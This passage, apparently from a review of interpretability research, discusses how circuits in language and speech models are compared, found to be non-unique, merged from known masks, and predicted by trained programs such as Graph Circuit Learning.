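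The two measures differ more when the circuits differ in size. A forecast listing all 384 heads in the model would contain the whole Colored Objects circuit and score 100% on the second measure, but only 7% on the first. IoU is the better default for scoring forecasts because it penalises long lists. Published figures use both measures. The 78% is an IoU, but the percentages that Merullo and colleagues give for "greater than" and world capitals are shares of the smaller circuit.

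Two sets of 29 and 28 heads, each drawn at random from the 384, would share about two heads on average (29 × 28 / 384). The probability of sharing 25 or more is below one in 10³⁰. The table gives the same calculation for the other two tasks, counting heads only.

| Task compared with IOI | Heads in its circuit | Shared with IOI | Expected by chance | IoU | Share of the smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
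| Colored Objects | 28 | 25 | 2.1 | 78% | 89% |
| "Greater than" | 9 | 3 | 0.7 | 9% | 33% |
| World capitals | 7 | 4 | 0.5 | 13% | 57% |

Colored Objects' overlap with IOI is 12 times the chance level. But the other two tasks also exceed that level, by factors of about four and eight, even though Merullo and colleagues describe them as fundamentally different from IOI. A prediction that beats chance is therefore only weak evidence that the forecaster understood the new task.

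The random draw is too weak a baseline because it treats every component as equally likely to matter. The problem is worse when MLP blocks are counted. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. Using EAP-IG, Li and Subramani extracted circuits of 22 to 25 components from it for six tasks, and almost all of these components were MLP blocks. Two random sets of that size would have an IoU of about 0.05. In the two Gemma models they tested, the IoU between circuits for different tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for IOI and for evaluating logical expressions were identical. By their counts, a forecaster who named all 26 MLP blocks and no heads would score about 0.78 on IOI and 0.92 on addition, without knowing anything about either task.

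### Consistent circuits that are not specific

Most circuit studies test whether removing a circuit harms performance on a task and whether the circuit can perform the task alone. Li and Subramani also tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same components recur from one example of the task to the next, and specific, meaning that a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. They tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

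For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit, S, consisted of the components that made this list in at least half of the examples. If Cᵢ is the list for example i, then reuse is the average of

|S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

over all the examples. With heads and MLP blocks as the units, median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6% under EAP-IG. It was 78.4% under relevance patching (RelP), a method that replaces the gradient in the attribution formula with a signal designed to conserve attribution from layer to layer. So at this level, a task's circuit is a fair summary of what happens on individual prompts.

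The circuits did much worse on specificity. Li and Subramani ablated each circuit and measured the accuracy lost on every task. Their specificity gap is the loss from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five circuits. The gap was 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP, so ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm as ablating the right one. Replacing the components' outputs with averages instead of zeros raised the gaps only slightly, to 1.6 and 6.9 points.

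Removing so many components does not by itself explain the harm. As a control, the researchers ablated random components from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. For EAP-IG circuits, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating the control did, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. The components in these circuits are therefore important, but for nearly everything the model does. For RelP circuits the difference was only 11%, so they are slightly more specific but much less important.

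To find out what the common components are, Li and Subramani looked at the 17 that belong to all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Six random sets of similar size would almost never have even one component in common. Fourteen of the 17 are MLP blocks, which the researchers did not analyse further. For the three heads, they recorded where each one attends from the last token of the prompt:

- Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink.
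- Head 9.21 divides its attention between that marker and the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.
- Head 15.18 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, including 34% on the digits in addition, 47% on the true and false values in Boolean logic and 47% on the names in IOI.

Head 15.18 may simply read whatever is important in the prompt, which would explain why it appears in both the IOI and addition circuits. Someone who had seen it only in IOI might have catalogued it as a head that reads names. Its appearance in the addition circuit would then look like a failed prediction or a surprising link between names and numbers. The simpler explanation is tentative, because the case study used only 16 prompts per task and examined where the heads attend, not what they write.

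Li and Subramani argue that the overlap between IOI and Colored Objects has the same ambiguity, since a shared head may reflect a shared algorithm or may be necessary for every task. Most of the 25 shared heads seem unlikely to be necessary for every task, because only a few of them reappear in the circuits for "greater than" and capitals. The repair of the Colored Objects circuit is also evidence for a shared algorithm.

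Some heads and blocks are task-specific. The researchers split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive parts, using only components that appeared in every example. Removing the shared part hurt performance most on every task except addition. The components exclusive to addition accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy on that task, compared with 25% on the others.

### Specific circuits that hardly recur

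The pattern reverses with smaller units. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single MLP neurons, ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's under EAP-IG, and by 26.8 points more under RelP. But median reuse fell to 3.9% under EAP-IG and 4.5% under RelP. The neurons that recur across examples make up a tiny part of what the model uses on any one prompt, so a forecaster has little to predict.

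In Gemma 2 2B, features behaved much like neurons. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of the improvement came from addition. The main advantage of feature circuits was their size. They were about as specific as neuron circuits but had a tenth of the units, with an average of 226 features instead of 2,242 neurons.

Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features sharply reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. A catalogue entry at this level that listed the recurring features would therefore describe the form of IOI prompts without explaining how the model answers them.

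None of the models is large, and none of the tasks requires several steps or a long answer. A larger model might have the capacity for circuits that are both stable and distinct. Li and Subramani also point out that overlap need not be a defect, since a model that reuses general operations may generalise better. However, general operations are easy for a forecaster to predict.

### Different circuits for the same task

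The highest score a forecast can reasonably reach may be well below 100%. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an average IoU of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56. So if EAP-IG supplies the target, its circuit for the wrong task would usually score higher than the RelP circuit for the right one.

Rewording the task can also change its circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits for variants of the same task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. For the top 5% of edges, the average IoU between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the model, task and kind of variation. A forecast with an IoU of 0.5 might therefore be as close to the target circuit as the circuit for another version of the same task is.

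A predicted circuit that overlaps with the real one might still be useless in practice. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits for two variants of an entity-binding task (tracking which items in a prompt belong together) had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.46. The first variant's circuit had a faithfulness of only 39% on the second variant, compared with 93% for the second variant's own circuit.

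### Two accurate circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for different circuits that could each perform IOI alone, with the signal on every other edge set to zero. The search gives each edge a score between 0 and 1 for keeping it. Training adjusts these scores so that the circuit answers correctly with few edges and the rest of the model can no longer do the task.

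When the search had returned one subnetwork, R, the researchers ran it again with a penalty for reusing R's edges:

L(R) = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges in R

Here E is the set of all edges in the model. The penalty rises with each old edge that the new subnetwork is likely to keep, so the search favors other routes where possible.

This produced two subnetworks with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the model's total. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either subnetwork, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges.

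The 4.1% came from a search designed to find dissimilar circuits, so it is not typical. When Chen and colleagues ran the search twice without the penalty, from different random starting points, the IoU was 18.5%. That is roughly ten times the chance level, so the search tends to return to some of the same edges. Still, a forecaster who submitted an exact copy of the first circuit as a prediction of the second would have scored only 18.5%. On eight other tasks, the corresponding figures were between 20% and 26%.

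The amount of overlap also depends on whether edges or nodes are compared. The two subnetworks with 4.1% of their edges in common share 64.2% of their nodes. Much of that node overlap could be due to chance, because one subnetwork contains 68% of the model's nodes and the other 73%. Random choices of that size would have an IoU of about 54%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to perform a task, so it shouldn't be treated as the only mechanism. A prediction that poorly matches a published circuit therefore isn't necessarily wrong, because it may describe another circuit that works. A good match may partly result from using the same search method to make the prediction and to find the published circuit.

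There is reason to doubt that the two subnetworks are independent. When the researchers removed the first one from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second subnetwork's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the model's other remaining edges interfered with the second subnetwork, or the 96 edges it shares with the first are disproportionately important.

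In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues reduced the edges common to many discovered IOI circuits to a path of three edges. This path alone reached 86.7% accuracy, and removing it from the discovered circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. So there is something like a common core, at least for IOI as a whole. But when the researchers divided the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they found accurate circuits that avoided all three edges.

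The path runs from the input through the first MLP block into the values of head 10.7, and from there to the output. Head 10.7 is the negative mover that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Nothing in the path feeds the head's queries or keys, so it can't attend selectively and presumably spreads its attention evenly. It would then lower the score of a name that occurs twice more than that of a name that occurs once, which gives the right answer without the duplicate-token, inhibition and mover heads of the published circuit. Accuracy on a choice between two names is therefore a lenient test that many different circuits can pass.

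Chen and colleagues also used Edge Pruning, another search method, with two different goals. When a circuit only had to favour the right answer, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an IoU of 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest IoU was 34%. They attribute the higher figure to edges that preserve parts of the output unrelated to the task. The increase also suggests that fewer circuits count as "correct" when a circuit has to reproduce more of the model's behaviour.

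The paper also argues theoretically that circuits need not be unique. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the model's output scores, then a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. The number of possible edge sets grows extremely fast with the size of the model. Once there are more sets than distinguishable sums, at least two sets must have nearly the same effect. But the number of distinguishable sums also grows exponentially with the number of prompts and scores the circuits must match. The argument explains why several circuits could exist, but the experiments are better evidence that they do.

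### Scoring a circuit by what it does

If several circuits can perform a task, a prediction should be scored on whether the predicted circuit works. Counting the components it shares with a known circuit is a poor substitute, even when the known circuit was carefully traced, because a circuit can contain the right heads and still lack the connections that make them useful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) took the smallest automatically discovered circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that included at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-traced one, and found that its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for "greater than" reached only 51%.

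Researchers can also test a circuit found for one task on another. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, do this by running the model on task A while keeping the normal signals only on the edges of task B's circuit. All other edges carry signals from an altered prompt with a different answer. Cross-task faithfulness is then

F = (m_B − m_altered) / (m_normal − m_altered)

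where m is the score on task A, such as a logit difference. The three versions of m come from the mixed run, the full model on the altered prompt and the full model on the normal prompt. A value of 1 means that B's circuit is enough to do task A, and 0 means that it contributes nothing.

Cross-task faithfulness can support a prediction that overlap counts against. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as grammatical agreement, and five required abilities such as reasoning or factual knowledge. The circuits for the form tasks were not especially similar to each other, so a prediction that these tasks share a mechanism would fail if judged by overlap. Cross-task faithfulness gives the prediction more support, because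 those circuits performed other form tasks better than they performed tasks in the second group.

Kisako and colleagues likewise found low edge overlap between most of their ten tasks, but clearer groupings in cross-task faithfulness. They suggest that a few edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks. If so, counting all edges equally understates what the circuits have in common, and a forecast could miss most of a circuit's edges but still include the most important ones.

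In the experiments, the circuit for finding the structure of "many students study" and the circuit for deciding which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first could not do each other's tasks. A catalogue might suggest the same circuit for both tasks because they are parsing problems, but the two measures gave evidence against that prediction.

Faithfulness tests can make a prediction seem more successful than it is if circuits are allowed more edges than their tasks need, because the extra edges may help with other tasks. When circuits were fixed at 2.5% of all edges, the Llama-3.1-8B circuit for writing out a sum in words could also solve sums reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the fixed size let in edges that writing in words doesn't need. When they instead used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, the Qwen3-8B circuits for writing sums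 in words became noticeably worse at other tasks.

### What a fair test needs

In the earlier task with three cities, two of which the prompt repeats, the forecaster should submit a prediction before anyone traces the circuit. It should list the components and connections and give the expected result of at least one intervention. It should also specify the discovery method, the size of the target circuit and the measure of overlap.

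The forecast should then be compared with a list of the components that appear most often in the model's other circuits, with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Medium, that list would include mover head 19.15, which contributes to IOI, Colored Objects and capitals. Predicting 19.15 for the cities task may well be correct, but it requires no knowledge of cities or repetition. The forecaster should get credit for what they predict beyond the common components. Because the list depends on which circuits are counted, they should come from varied tasks, excluding the new one.

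Random controls are still useful for interventions. Ablating the predicted components should do more damage than ablating random sets with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks from the same layers. But Li and Subramani's results show that these controls are not enough, because the circuit for an unrelated task would often pass too. The test should therefore also measure how ablating other tasks' circuits affects the cities task, and how ablating the predicted circuit affects other tasks. The function induction heads that Ye and colleagues found nearly meet this standard, since removing them left ordinary addition intact.

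Researchers should also run the predicted circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated, and compare its faithfulness with that of a same-sized circuit discovered from scratch. Running from-scratch discovery twice gives a realistic ceiling for the overlap score. If the two resulting circuits share only 20% of their edges, a forecast that matches one of them on 18% is about as good as the method allows. A forecast with low overlap but high faithfulness may be a different circuit that works. If overlap is high but faithfulness is low, the forecast probably has the right parts with the wrong connections.

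## Can known circuits be combined into a circuit for a new behaviour?

Researchers have merged known circuits into one that performs a task neither original could perform. In the clearest case, though, a forecaster with a catalogue could not have predicted the result from the definitions of the original tasks, and so would not have known which circuits to merge.

A merged circuit can succeed by keeping the skills of its parts, by gaining a skill that none of them had, or by matching what the full model does on the new task. There is fairly good evidence that old skills can survive, especially when researchers check each step of the merge. New skills have appeared a few times. Hardly anyone has compared a merged circuit with the full model on the new task. This comparison matters most for a catalogue, because a merged circuit that performs the task differently from the model doesn't explain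 how the model performs it.

### Circuits as masks

If a model has N components, a list of N ones and zeros can represent any set of them. This list is a binary mask, m, where mᵢ = 1 if component i belongs to the circuit and mᵢ = 0 if the researcher ablates it. The simplest way to merge circuits A and B is to take the union of their masks, which keeps every component that either circuit contains:

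mᵢ(A ∪ B) = max(mᵢ(A), mᵢ(B))

Taking the union of masks requires no training, so someone with a catalogue of them could do it immediately. But a mask records only which components are on, not the order of two operations or the number of times to perform one. For example, the union of a mask with itself is the same mask, so a union can't represent performing an operation twice.

### Ten operations on strings

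Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested unions on tasks that are related by design. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols. Its encoder reads an instruction such as "echo A B C D", and its decoder writes the answer one symbol at a time. Four of the operations take two strings and join them or discard one. The other six take a single string:

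| Operation | Output for A B C D | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | 100% |
| echo | A B C D D | 99.9% |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D | 94.3% |
| reverse | D C B A | 98.9% |
| swap | D B C A | 99.6% |
| shift | B C D A | 99.2% |

Mondorf and colleagues treated each number in the output of an attention or MLP block as a separate component. For each one, they trained a dial between 0 and 1 that mixes the component's real value with its average over the task's prompts. A dial at 1 leaves the component alone, and a dial at 0 ablates it. Training minimises

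L = mismatch + λ · Σ σ(βsᵢ)

where the mismatch is between the circuit's output and the full model's. The dial for component i is σ(βsᵢ), in which sᵢ is the number that training adjusts and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers increased β as training went on, which pushed every dial towards 0 or 1, and the final settings became the mask.

The constant λ penalises open dials, so the size of a circuit depends partly on the λ the researcher chooses. For copy, raising λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² cut the share of components in the circuit from 30% to 2%, but faithfulness fell from 0.999 to 0.228. With the settings Mondorf and colleagues chose, the copy circuit has about 13% of the components, and the largest of the ten circuits has 39%. All six single-string circuits have a faithfulness above 0.94 on their own tasks.

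They also tested the method on models whose circuits they already knew. They wrote short programs for four of the operations and compiled them into the weights of tiny transformers using a tool called Tracr. The method recovered the compiled circuits.

### A new skill from an unlikely pair

The union of the repeat and reverse circuits performs echo with 78% accuracy, compared with 6% for the repeat circuit alone and 0% for the reverse circuit alone. An answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right, so guessing can't explain the result. The union of the swap and reverse circuits has a weaker effect on shift, with 33% accuracy, compared with 7% for swap alone and 0% for reverse alone.

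Nobody would have predicted the echo result from the operations' definitions. Repeating a string and reversing it, in either order, turns A B C D into D C B A D C B A. One could suggest afterwards that the combined circuit writes the string forwards and then backwards, producing A B C D D C B A, which begins with the right answer for echo. But the circuit would then have to stop after the fifth symbol, which neither repeat nor reverse requires. There is also no obvious reason in the definitions why merging the swap and repeat circuits should help with reverse, yet the merged circuit is 56% accurate on reverse, compared with 27% for swap alone and 12% for repeat alone.

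Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the activity of the first towards a region where the model can solve one of its other tasks. This explanation is tentative, and it doesn't let us predict which task will benefit.

Echo was not new to the model, which had learned all ten operations. The prompt still contains the word "echo", so the union may simply have restored enough components for the model to respond to that word as usual. Adding components must eventually restore every skill, because the union of all possible circuits is the full model. A useful control would add the same number of randomly chosen components to the repeat circuit and test it on echo, but Mondorf and colleagues don't report one.

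The control matters because a network may have spare ways to perform a task. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes an experiment on small networks that add numbers, which removed the hidden-layer weights that a mask had selected for a task. The remaining hidden weights still performed the task with about 90% accuracy. In such a network, the union of two circuits could become able to perform a task by completing one of several alternative circuits for it, even if the two circuits had no special relationship to the task.

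### Why copy does not yield repeat

The copy circuit can't perform repeat, although the two look like a much better pair for prediction because repeating a string means copying it twice. The repeat circuit does perform copy, with 90% accuracy.

To repeat a string, the decoder must return to the first symbol after writing the last one and delay the end-of-answer marker. Copying requires neither step, so the training that shrank the copy circuit did not favour keeping components that serve only those steps. Merging the copy circuit with itself adds nothing, so a union can't supply them either. Repeating a string by copying it twice would require something outside the circuit to run it again and join the results.

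The copy circuit also tends to keep copying on prompts for other tasks. On swap prompts, its faithfulness is 0.64 over the whole answer but only 0.01 at the positions where swapping and copying give different symbols. Judged only by the whole-answer average, the copy circuit would wrongly seem like a promising starting point for swap.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with skills stored as trained prompts instead of circuits. Pairs of skills that succeeded 88 to 100% of the time when run one after the other succeeded at most 7.6% of the time when combined in a single run.

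### What merging does to old skills

In the string model, a union often fails to keep both skills, even though it contains every component of both original circuits. The table gives the accuracy before and after merging for three more unions. In the last column, "before" means the accuracy of the better original circuit.

| Union | Skill of the circuit named first | Skill of the circuit named second | Largest gain on another task |
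|---|---|---|---|
| swap ∪ repeat | swap: 94% → 84% | repeat: 86% → 0% | reverse: 27% → 56% |
| reverse ∪ echo | reverse: 96% → 80% | echo: 93% → 6% | swap: 8% → 27% |
| shift ∪ echo | shift: 95% → 56% | echo: 93% → 46% | copy: 83% → 94% |

The union of the swap and repeat circuits contains the whole repeat circuit but never repeats a string correctly. One reason may be that each circuit was trained with everything outside it held at fixed average values. In the union, some of those components vary with the input again, which can disrupt a circuit trained without that variation.

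The order in which a union names its two circuits also matters, because Mondorf and colleagues fixed the components outside both circuits at their averages from the first circuit's task. The second circuit therefore runs with values it was not trained with. In all three unions, the second circuit lost more performance than the first, which suggests that these averages cause part of the loss. Reversing the order of each union would be a simple way to test this.

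In GPT-2 small, unions of circuits preserved skills much better. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained masks over both the model's weights and the connections between its components to find circuits for six English grammar tasks. One task is to continue "Katherine can't help" with "herself" instead of "himself", and another is to continue "Raymond is selling this" with "sketch" instead of "sketches". They then merged the circuits in pairs and tested each union on both original tasks.

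Accuracy fell only from 96.8% to 93.3% on average, and from 100% to 80.3% in the worst case. In four of the 30 tests, the union was more accurate than the original circuit.

Several differences could explain why these unions did better than the ones in the string model. Yu and colleagues set everything outside a circuit to zero, so no circuit had to run with another task's averages. Their circuits were also far smaller, with less than 2% of the model's weights and 2 to 6% of its connections, so they had fewer chances to conflict. The test was easier too, because a random choice between two words is right half the time, while a string operation requires the whole answer to be correct. Yu and colleagues did not test the unions on any new task, so their experiment shows that existing skills can coexist, but it does not show that merging circuits creates new skills.

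Evidence from larger models also suggests that two mechanisms can coexist in one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes a search in Llama-3.1-8B on an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits found on addition alone and entity binding alone scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but close to zero or below on each other's. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 98% were also in at least one of the single-task circuits.

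This circuit came from a new search rather than a union, so the search could leave out edges that caused conflicts. Most of its edges belonged to only one of the two single-task circuits (55% to entity binding and 15% to addition), so it seems to contain two mechanisms side by side. A merged circuit that performs both tasks may likewise contain two largely separate mechanisms.

How a network was trained may affect how easily its parts separate. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks on five arithmetic rules with a penalty that discourages using many weights. The union of the masks for several rules preserved performance on those rules, with worse performance on the others. Without the penalty, even a single rule's mask only partly preserved performance on that rule. Shi and colleagues also rebuilt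 a composite calculation without retraining by reconnecting extracted parts along different routes, though the network had already learned that calculation. Most language models are trained without such a penalty, so their circuits may be harder to take apart and reassemble.

### Thirty-nine speech circuits

The largest merge so far is in speech recognition. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) merged circuits from HuBERT, a transformer that converts recorded speech into vectors. They started with 15 circuits for English vowels and 24 for consonants. Each circuit detects whether a particular sound, or phoneme, occurs in a recording of a two-phoneme syllable. To identify the vowel in a recording, they chose the vowel detector whose confidence exceeded its own threshold by the most.

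Wei and colleagues present this as a step beyond the string-editing study. In that study, Mondorf and colleagues used Tracr only to validate their method for finding circuits. All their unions came from the 58-million-parameter model, which had learned the operations from data. Wei and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues before them, are therefore wrong to describe the study as limited to toy models generated with Tracr. The broader point about scale stands, because the 58-million-parameter model is still small and specialised.

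Plain unions of the vowel circuits worked much worse than running the circuits separately. Wei and colleagues identified two problems.

**Density domination.** Some circuits kept 2 to 3% of the weights and others 15 to 20%, so the union behaved like the denser circuit. To compensate, the researchers rescaled each circuit within each array of weights or connections. If circuit i keeps a share dᵢ of an array, its entries are multiplied by

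scaleᵢ = t / dᵢ, where t = (d₁ · d₂ · … · d_N)^(1/N)

For two circuits with densities of 2% and 18%, t is 6%, so the sparse circuit's entries are multiplied by 3 and the dense circuit's by one third. This restores the balance, but the merged system then runs parts of HuBERT at different strengths than the original model does.

Two circuits can interfere even when they have the same density, because a weight that one needs may harm the other. Rescaling can't solve this, so Wei and colleagues used a greedy test. They went through the arrays from input to output, replacing the circuits' separate masks for each array with their union. They kept each change only if every circuit's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, stayed within 0.02 of its score before merging. With this test, merged pairs performed about as well as separate circuits.

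The test requires many more checks as the number of circuits grows, because each proposed change has to be checked on every circuit in the group. Adding the 15 vowels one at a time requires 119 checks per array. Merging them into pairs, then merging the pairs into groups of four, and so on, requires only 59. In general, the number of checks grows with n² when n circuits are added one at a time, but with n log n when they are merged in this balanced way.

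The balanced schedule was also more accurate than adding circuits one at a time, correctly identifying 81.8% of vowels compared with 77.9%. The unmerged circuits identified 82.3%. A third schedule, which always merges the most similar groups first, reached 82.2% but can require as much computation as adding circuits one at a time.

A tree stores the results. Its leaves hold the original masks, and each branching point records which arrays the circuits below it can share. If two vowels can share an array but a larger group can't, the tree still records what the two vowels share. A method that started afresh at each stage would give every vowel its own mask again.

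### Who supplied the plan?

Wei and colleagues used one tree for vowels and another for consonants to transcribe whole syllables, which no single phoneme circuit could do. The system identified both phonemes in the right order 64.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the same system with unmerged circuits. Chance would be 1 in 720, given 15 vowels, 24 consonants and two possible orders.

However, the merging didn't produce this ability, since the unmerged system had it too. It came from a procedure that people had designed for joining the parts. A separate circuit, trained for the purpose, decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the system then puts each tree's output into the appropriate slot. The 66.0% is also about what two recognisers running side by side would achieve. If the vowel is right 82.3% of the time and the errors are independent, a consonant recogniser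 that is right 80% of the time would bring the combined accuracy to about 66%.

The plan was easy to write because a syllable is, by definition, a sequence of phonemes. For most language-model behaviours, writing the plan is the hard part. For example, to assemble a circuit for Colored Objects from known parts, someone would need to know that some component must direct the mover heads to the right object, a step the IOI circuit doesn't contain.

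Every merge also depended on labelled recordings, because the greedy test measured each detector's F1 score. The test used phoneme labels, not syllable labels, so the syllable result shows that merged parts can work in a larger procedure that the merge wasn't tuned for. But a researcher couldn't have built the same system from the 39 masks alone. Naive union, the method that needs no data, failed on the vowels.

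At least two phonemes share a mask in 99.5% of the arrays, but all of them share one in only 30.3%. The phonemes therefore use overlapping circuits with some unshared parts, rather than a single circuit for syllables.

### Comparing a merged circuit with the full model

Wei and colleagues compare their transcriber with unmerged circuits but not with the full HuBERT model on the same syllable task. The 1.2-point loss therefore measures the effect of merging. We can't tell from it whether HuBERT, given a suitable output layer, would transcribe syllables equally well or make the same mistakes.

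The merged vowel circuits probably did better than the full model they came from, scoring 81.8% on test data against the model's 79.8%. The full-model figure that Wei, Dunbar and Penn give for vowels, 86.4%, makes the circuits look slightly worse than the model, but it is the accuracy on training data, taken from their earlier paper, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026).

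The earlier paper found a larger gap in the same direction. A single circuit trained to tell all 15 vowels apart reached 89.2% on test data, nearly ten points above the full model with the same kind of output layer. The higher accuracy is useful in engineering, but a circuit that outperforms its model can't be an exact account of what the model does. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, so it can create new abilities as well as find those the model already has.

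The researchers tested this by training masks on a version of HuBERT with random weights. The resulting circuits identified 77.3% of vowels and 57.4% of consonants, compared with 89.2% and 79.4% for circuits from the trained model. Pretraining clearly helped, but most of the vowel score was achievable without it. *Break It Down* (2023) likewise reports in an appendix that masks over a randomly initialised language model could produce subnetworks that favoured the task the masks were trained for.

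In the string-editing experiments, the comparison with the full model is possible, and the unions do poorly:

| Task | Best reported union | Circuit trained for the task | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| echo | 78% | 93% | 99.9% |
| reverse, without its own circuit | 56% | 96% | 98.9% |
| shift, without its own circuit | 33% | 95% | 99.2% |

The echo union gets more than a fifth of the answers wrong on a task where the model makes almost no mistakes. Even its correct answers may come from a different computation, since accuracy doesn't measure whether it uses the same components as the circuit trained for echo. Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness for their individual circuits but reported only accuracy for the unions. Measuring the echo union's faithfulness and comparing its components with those of the echo circuit would show whether the repeat and reverse circuits contain part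 of the model's own method for echo or only produce the answer in another way.

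## Can a program learn from past circuits to find new ones?

It can, to a limited extent. Researchers have trained programs on some tasks and used them to find circuits for others. But these programs need new measurements for every task, and the best methods that start from scratch usually find smaller or more accurate circuits. The programs' output is a list of edges or components, without an explanation of what each one does.

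In amortised circuit discovery, researchers train a predictor once and reuse it on every later task. The predictor stores what it has learned from past circuits in its weights, usually in a form that nobody can read as a set of entries. In a catalogue, by contrast, a reader can look up head 9.9 and check both its stated role and the evidence for it.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) compares the two approaches on a related problem, labelling features in Llama-3.1-8B. For each new feature, the lookup method found the most similar feature in its collection and copied its label. The trained predictor was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the same collection to generate labels. The trained predictor scored 76.2 out of 100 and the lookup method 58.5, based on a language model's ratings of how well their labels agreed with the new features'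 stored labels. Trained on less than 1% of the collection, the predictor still reached 71% of its final score, or about 54.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to predict the results of patching experiments on itself. Each experiment replaced the model's activity at one token, across a quarter of its layers, with activity from another prompt. After training, the model correctly predicted whether its answer would change, and to what, in 64% of cases, up from 5%. Such predictions might replace some experiments, but a quarter of the layers is far too large a region to pinpoint a circuit.

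### Models with known circuits

A program that learns from examples needs circuits that are known to be right, and we can't get them from ordinary language models. Even for IOI in GPT-2 small, researchers have found several circuits that work. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers with circuits fixed in advance. These models are semi-synthetic because people specify the circuit but ordinary training sets the weights.

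Nearly all of them start as short programs that Tracr, the compiler used in the string-editing study, turns into transformers. A compiled transformer has a known circuit, but most of its weights are zero, so a discovery method that works on it may fail on a normal model. Gupta and colleagues then train a second transformer to copy the compiled one's internal computation. They assign each component of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new one, which also has spare heads, and train for three goals:

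- The new model gives the right answers.
- If the researchers replace a compiled component's output with its output on another input, and do the same to its counterpart in the new model, both models give the same answer.
- Replacing the output of a spare component doesn't change the answer.

Earlier versions of this training lacked the third goal, so components outside the intended circuit could do part of the computation. With all three goals, the weights look much more like those of a normally trained transformer than Tracr's do. But each model performs only one task, so its components, unlike GPT-2's, never have to serve several tasks at once.

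### Graph Circuit Learning

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, used these models to train a program called Graph Circuit Learning (GCL). For every edge in a model, GCL estimates whether the edge belongs to the circuit. It works as follows:

1. It represents the model as a graph of heads and MLP blocks, with every possible edge between them.
2. It runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt with the relevant information changed, then runs a backward pass on the clean prompt. For each edge, it records the sending component's activity in both runs, the signal along the edge in both runs, and the gradient at each end.
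3. It converts these records into vectors of a fixed length, because the models differ in width.
4. A graph neural network updates each edge's vector using the vectors of edges that lead into it or out of it. This exchange is called message passing.
5. It combines the results over all tokens and prompts into one score per edge.

During training, Tan and colleagues compare the scores with the known circuit and adjust the network. For a new model and task, they keep the network fixed and repeat the five steps.

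The records from step 2 contain everything needed to compute edge attribution patching (EAP) scores, so GCL could learn to compute these scores and correct them using nearby edges. Nearby edges might help because the joint effect of two signals entering the same component can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Tan and colleagues used 25 cases for training and cross-validation and held out 16 for the final test. When they checked that no held-out case shared a program or circuit with a training case, it became clear that the benchmark has little variety. They discarded 48 of the 84 InterpBench models they considered because those models' circuits duplicated the circuits of eight others. The 25 training cases fall into only seven groups of related cases. The models are also small. The largest in the test has 1,520 edges, while GPT-2 small has about 32,000.

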